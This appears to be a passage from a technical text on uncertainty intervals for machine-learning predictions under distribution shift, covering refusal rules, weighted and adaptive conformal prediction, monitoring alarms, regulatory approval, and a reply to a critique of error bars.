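The laboratory's problem fits the first of these descriptions. If its noise turned out to be skewed, it could fit quantiles to the errors of the Gaussian process. Its 400 measurements are few enough that it could also run every method and compare the results, much as Liu and colleagues combined different potentials. At x = 5 the intervals would all centre near 20. At x = 14 the centres are 21 for the Gaussian processes with the squared exponential kernel, 29 for the tree model, about 33 for both the ensemble and the quantile network, and 38 for the straight-line kernel. None of the methods gives a reliable warning by itself, but a disagreement of 17 units between them is hard to overlook.

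## Using the intervals in operation: refusing, reweighting and updating

The methods differ by 17 units at x = 14, so the laboratory should not rely on any single interval there, but it still has to decide what the system should return for that query. When conditions in use differ from those in training, the system can refuse to give an interval, reweight its old calibration errors to match the new inputs, or update its margin as new outcomes arrive. Reweighting works only if some old cases resemble the new ones, and updating works only if somebody measures the outcomes. Every system should have a rule for refusing, because refusal requires neither similar cases nor new measurements.

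### Refusing to answer

The simplest rule is to refuse any query whose interval is wider than the largest useful width. With a limit of 10, the laboratory would refuse the wide Gaussian process's interval at x = 14, which is 39 wide, but accept those from the deep ensemble, the quantile network, the tree model and the tight Gaussian process, all of which miss the true value. A width rule therefore works only to the extent that a method's intervals are wider where its errors are larger.

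A distance rule uses only the inputs. The laboratory's shifted test supported a limit of half a unit past the data, so the laboratory could refuse every query above 10.5. With several inputs, it could measure the distance to the nearest training cases, dividing each input by a length-scale so that changes in unimportant inputs count for less. A distance rule refuses some harmless queries and accepts any query close to the training data, even if the relation between x and y has changed. The two rules fail in different ways, so it makes sense to refuse a query if either rule rejects it.

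The threshold should come from held-out cases that are not used to report the result, a precaution the SLAC study of electron bunches did not take. Refusing queries also changes the coverage of the rest. Suppose 1,000 queries have 95% coverage, so 50 misses, and a width rule refuses the 200 widest intervals, which contain only two of the misses. The other 800 queries then have 48 misses and a coverage of 94%. To correct this, the laboratory can apply the same rule to the calibration cases and compute the margin from those it accepts. If the laboratory fixed the rule beforehand and the rule depends only on the input, the accepted calibration cases and the accepted new ones are still exchangeable.

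For refused cases, Lawal and colleagues suggest a conservative default, an extra engineering margin, human review or a new measurement. They point out that refusing passes the decision on without resolving the uncertainty. A bearing with no usable prediction could go on the list for the next shutdown. A controller that has a millisecond to act cannot wait for a reviewer, so it needs a simpler controller to fall back on. It also helps to estimate the review workload in advance. If a rule refuses 5% of ordinary cases and the system makes 1,000 predictions a day, reviewers get 50 cases a day even when nothing unusual happens. At ten minutes each, that is more than eight hours of work.

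### Reweighting the calibration errors

Refusal would be wasteful at the power plant from the first section, which has plenty of hot days on record but will see more of them this summer. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reuse the old errors by giving more weight to those from conditions that have become more common. The weight is the density ratio:

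w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in the calibration data)

If hot days rise from a quarter to three quarters of the total, a hot day has a weight of 3 and a cool day a weight of 1/3. For a new input x, calibration case i then receives the share

w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

and the new case receives the share w(x) divided by the same sum. The method sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and adds up their shares until the total reaches 95%. The error at that point is the margin. The new case's own error is unknown and could be any size, so its share counts as an infinite error at the end of the list. When all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal calibration.

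If the density ratio is known and the relation between x and y has not changed, the average coverage is at least the nominal level. The ratio only needs to be correct up to a constant factor, which cancels. In practice, users estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This requires a batch of new inputs but not their outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, uses the same strategy for label shift, where the frequencies of the outcomes change instead of those of the inputs.

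Reweighting has a price, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine the margin. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the power plant has 400 calibration days, 100 of them hot. The weights sum to 400 and their squares sum to 933, so the effective sample size is about 171. The margin is about as precise as one computed from 171 unweighted days.

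A stronger shift can make the interval infinite. Suppose a tenth of the laboratory's 100 calibration cases lie between x = 9 and x = 10, and nine tenths of the new queries will fall there. Those ten cases each have a weight of 9 and the others 0.11, which gives an effective sample size of about 12. A new query in that region has 9/109, or 8.3%, of the total weight. This leaves less than 95% for the calibration errors, so the 95% interval is infinite even though the laboratory has ten measurements nearby. It would need 171 calibration cases for a finite interval. In general, a 95% interval at an input with density ratio w needs about 19w calibration cases, compared with 19 when nothing has shifted. At x = 14, where there are no calibration data, the ratio is infinite and no number of cases between 0 and 10 is enough.

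In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a nominal level of 90%. They resampled the test data to favour some frequencies and flow conditions. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary conformal margin covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, the exact weights 90.8%, and weights estimated by logistic regression or a random forest 91.0%. The test suited logistic regression because its form matched the artificial shift exactly. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of its intervals were still much longer.

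### Reweighting in the engineering benchmark

The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues was a harder test of the method. They applied the weights to conformalised quantile regression and estimated the density ratio with a classifier. The table shows results for 95% intervals, averaged over five runs. The coverage figures include only the answered cases.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample size | Refused | Coverage | Hard shift: effective sample size | Refused | Coverage |
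|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 46 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 10 | 100% | – |
| Ship compressor | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofans | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 367 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 33 | 68% | 0.95 |

Under soft shift, reweighting improved coverage, as expected from theory. On the six datasets where selection followed a known formula, the same models had average coverage of 0.95 with weights and 0.91 without, and coverage in the worst group of 0.92 with weights and 0.83 without. However, reweighting required refusing cases wherever the effective sample size was small.

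Under hard shift, the method refused 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five extrapolation datasets. Refusing is right there because the calibration data contain no information about the errors. Of the four datasets with any answered cases, three had coverage close to nominal on those cases, but concrete had only 0.67. That figure is imprecise because the method answered only about eight concrete specimens per run, but it is a reason not to treat the few answers as safe.

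More accurate weights would not have reduced the refusals. Lawal and colleagues tested this under soft shift on six datasets for which they knew the exact density ratio. With exact weights, the method refused 28% of cases instead of 26%, and coverage on the cases it answered did not change significantly. They did not run the test under hard shift, but the exact ratio is infinite for the extrapolation datasets, so with exact weights the method would refuse every case.

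The effective sample size can also mislead. For concrete, it was larger under hard shift than under soft shift (60 against 38), but the method refused 97% of cases under hard shift and only 26% under soft shift. The formula includes only the calibration cases' weights, while extrapolation shows up in the weight of the new case. An operator should therefore track both the effective sample size and the refusal rate.

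The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal calibration. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the particular calibration set in hand gives enough coverage with high confidence, by raising the level of the weighted quantile. But a simple bound depends on the largest density ratio. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 for a small group and 0.99 for everyone else, and under such a bound the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. The paper therefore caps the ratio at a chosen maximum and works out when this gives narrower intervals than the alternatives.

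### Updating as outcomes arrive

Reweighting cannot correct a change in the relation between x and y. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that can respond to any kind of shift, provided that the true value becomes known after each prediction. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration errors as the margin, and then adjusts the rate:

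αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which the paper sets to 0.005. With a 5% target, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If the laboratory starts at 5% and the first two readings fall outside the interval but the third falls inside, the working rate αₜ goes from 0.05 to 0.04525, then 0.0405, then 0.04075. With normal errors, the margin widens from ±1.96 standard deviations to ±2.00 and then ±2.05, before narrowing slightly.

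If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and the next reading must be a hit, which raises αₜ. If αₜ rises above one, the interval is empty and the next reading must be a miss, which lowers αₜ. So αₜ stays within a fixed range, which is possible only if the average miss rate approaches the target over time. This holds for any data. With the laboratory's settings, the miss rate after T readings is within 191/T of 5%. This worst-case bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 readings and reaches one point only after 19,100. A step size of 0.05 would bring it to one point after 2,000 readings, but a single miss would then cut αₜ from 5% to 0.25%.

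A method can keep its long-run average coverage with intervals that nobody could use. If the laboratory's instrument drifts by 2 and the method keeps using 99 old calibration errors, the largest of which is 2.7, the working rate reaches zero after about 30 readings. From then on, the interval is infinite about 80% of the time and the finite intervals miss about a quarter of the readings, so average coverage is still 95%.

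The solution is to update the model and its errors as well as the working rate, as Gibbs and Candès did in their 2021 experiments. They forecast the daily volatility of stocks with a model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. Intervals with a fixed 10% miss rate failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals had coverage close to 90%, which varied over 500-day windows no more than expected by chance. Coverage varied much more when the score was the raw error instead of the error relative to the predicted volatility.

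Gibbs and Candès left open what to do when outcomes arrive late or in batches, which is a serious limit in engineering. A bearing's true life is known only once it fails, and is never known if the planner replaces the bearing early.

### Forgetting old errors

A simpler approach is to give recent errors more weight according to a schedule fixed in advance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* suggests a weight of ρᵏ for an error from k readings ago, with ρ slightly below 1, and bounds the loss of coverage for two kinds of change. If the distribution changed abruptly k readings ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 readings and 5 points after 300. If the distribution drifts gradually, by at most ε per reading in total variation distance, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 points for the same ρ and ε = 0.0001.

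A smaller ρ forgets faster but leaves fewer effective readings, about 199 for ρ = 0.99. When ρ is below 0.95, a 95% interval is always infinite, because the unknown new error carries at least 1 − ρ of the total weight, which is more than 5%. Weights fixed in advance, unlike estimated density ratios, preserve the coverage guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

The paper tested the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2%, and giving recent errors more weight raised this to 89.0%. Giving recent data more weight in the regression fit as well raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals 7% narrower than the ordinary ones.

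Later methods try to remove the need to choose the speed of adaptation in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds on short-term performance that don't require knowing the size of the shift. The method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) tracks recent coverage and resets the margin once the old estimate has become statistically unreliable. If a laboratory discards all its old errors at a reset, it needs at least 19 new readings before it can give a finite 95% interval again.

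### Alarms with and without outcomes

An operator also needs to know when to stop relying on the intervals, and the available alarms depend on whether outcomes arrive.

| Alarm | Needs outcomes | Responds to changed inputs | Responds to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier separating recent inputs from calibration inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Effective sample size and refusal rate | No | Yes | No |
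| Count of misses | Yes | If errors outgrow the intervals | Yes |
| Average signed error | Yes | If predictions become biased | If predictions become biased |

The input alarms can be confusing under the conditional shifts in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark. For turbofans with the new type of fault, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 37%, but the effective sample size was 367, about the same as the 344 for familiar engines. For the air-quality sensor, the effective sample size fell from 579 to 33 in winter. An operator would have noticed this drop, but could not have told whether only the weather had changed or the sensor's response had changed too. The laboratory's instrument drift would trigger neither alarm, because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

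Counting misses detects large drops in coverage more reliably than small ones. Suppose the operator applies the earlier test to every new block of 20 independent readings, raising an alarm at four or more misses. If coverage has dropped to 72%, roughly what the Gaussian process had on the winter air-quality data, each block has an 85% chance of raising the alarm. If coverage has dropped to 90%, the chance is only 13%. A sound method also triggers the alarm in 1.6% of blocks, which gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 blocks, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown.

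A small drift shows up sooner in the average signed error than in the coverage. If the laboratory's instrument drifts by 0.5, coverage falls only from 95% to 92%, which takes hundreds of readings to notice. But the average of 50 errors has a standard deviation of 0.14, so this drift shifts it by 3.5 standard deviations.

Slow rises and falls in coverage can cancel out in an overall average. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* avoids this problem because it uses the largest deviation of coverage over any stretch of time. Where outcomes are expensive to measure, the operator should measure a random sample of the answered queries, because checking only the suspicious ones gives no estimate of coverage for the rest.

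### Approve, restrict or refuse

Regulators have only partly settled what evidence a machine-learning model needs. The NRC's 95/95 criterion for reactor fuel sets a probability and a confidence level, but the supporting evidence applies only to the conditions tested. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, wrote in 2025 that there are very few quantitative metrics for verifying and validating machine-learning models. They say metrics still have to be developed in areas such as use in unseen domains, and they consider reproducibility, from data processing to deployment, very important for licensing. These are the researchers' views, not NRC requirements.

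The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme have consulted on Annex 22, which covers artificial intelligence in medicines manufacturing, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a draft in November 2026, so operators have to set part of the standard themselves. It helps to do this separately for each range of conditions.

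The laboratory could approve the model for x between 0 and 10 if the intervals pass the coverage checks on new data and are narrower than the largest useful width, and if somebody regularly measures a sample of outcomes. The approval should have an expiry date. If someone had approved the air-quality sensor in November based on its autumn results, the model would have been failing in December.

Between 10 and 10.5, the laboratory could allow restricted use, with a wider margin and a person checking each decision that depends on the interval. The same restrictions suit a model used in a familiar range after its instrument has been replaced, until new readings confirm the old relation. A restriction needs a condition for lifting it, such as a maximum number of misses in a fixed number of readings.

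At x = 14 the laboratory should refuse to use the five intervals that miss the truth or are too wide. It could accept the straight-line kernel's interval if an engineer has a physical reason to expect the line to continue. Otherwise, it has to measure there. It would have enough data to retrain the model long before it had the 59 readings needed for a 95/95 test.

### Does an interval leave out most of the uncertainty?

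Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues that the whole approach is too narrow. Recht says uncertainty quantification almost always means error bars, which researchers build with a handful of tricks. Their stated probability depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and "a good engineer will just multiply their error bars by 2". Recht also doubts that intervals change many policy decisions, and argues that people want to know what to do if the forecast is wrong and that most sources of uncertainty cannot be expressed as a number.

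Much of this is right, and is supported by the loss of coverage under hard shift, which nothing in the training data revealed. But doubling the intervals does not replace checking them. At x = 14, the doubled interval would contain the true value of 38 for the deep ensemble, but not for the quantile network, the tree model or the tight Gaussian process. If errors are normal, a doubled 95% interval covers 72% of true values when errors grow by a factor of 3.6, as they did for concrete, and 4% when they grow 70-fold, as they did for the yachts. On familiar inputs, doubling makes a calibrated interval twice as wide as it needs to be.

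Recht's main example is economic growth, which has one outcome per quarter under conditions that never quite repeat, so the probability in such a forecast is very hard to check. A beam diagnostic or a weather model makes thousands of similar predictions, and anyone with the outcomes can count how many fell outside their intervals. Intervals also change decisions in engineering, as when the bearing planner chose an earlier replacement date.

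All of this is compatible with Recht's request for a plan in case the forecast is wrong, and the rules for refused cases are a start on one. An operator could go further and attach to every interval a short list of what the interval leaves out. The laboratory's list would include instrument drift since the last reference measurement and any change of slope beyond x = 10. It should also include the name of the person who will take the reading at x = 14 and what the laboratory will do until the result arrives.
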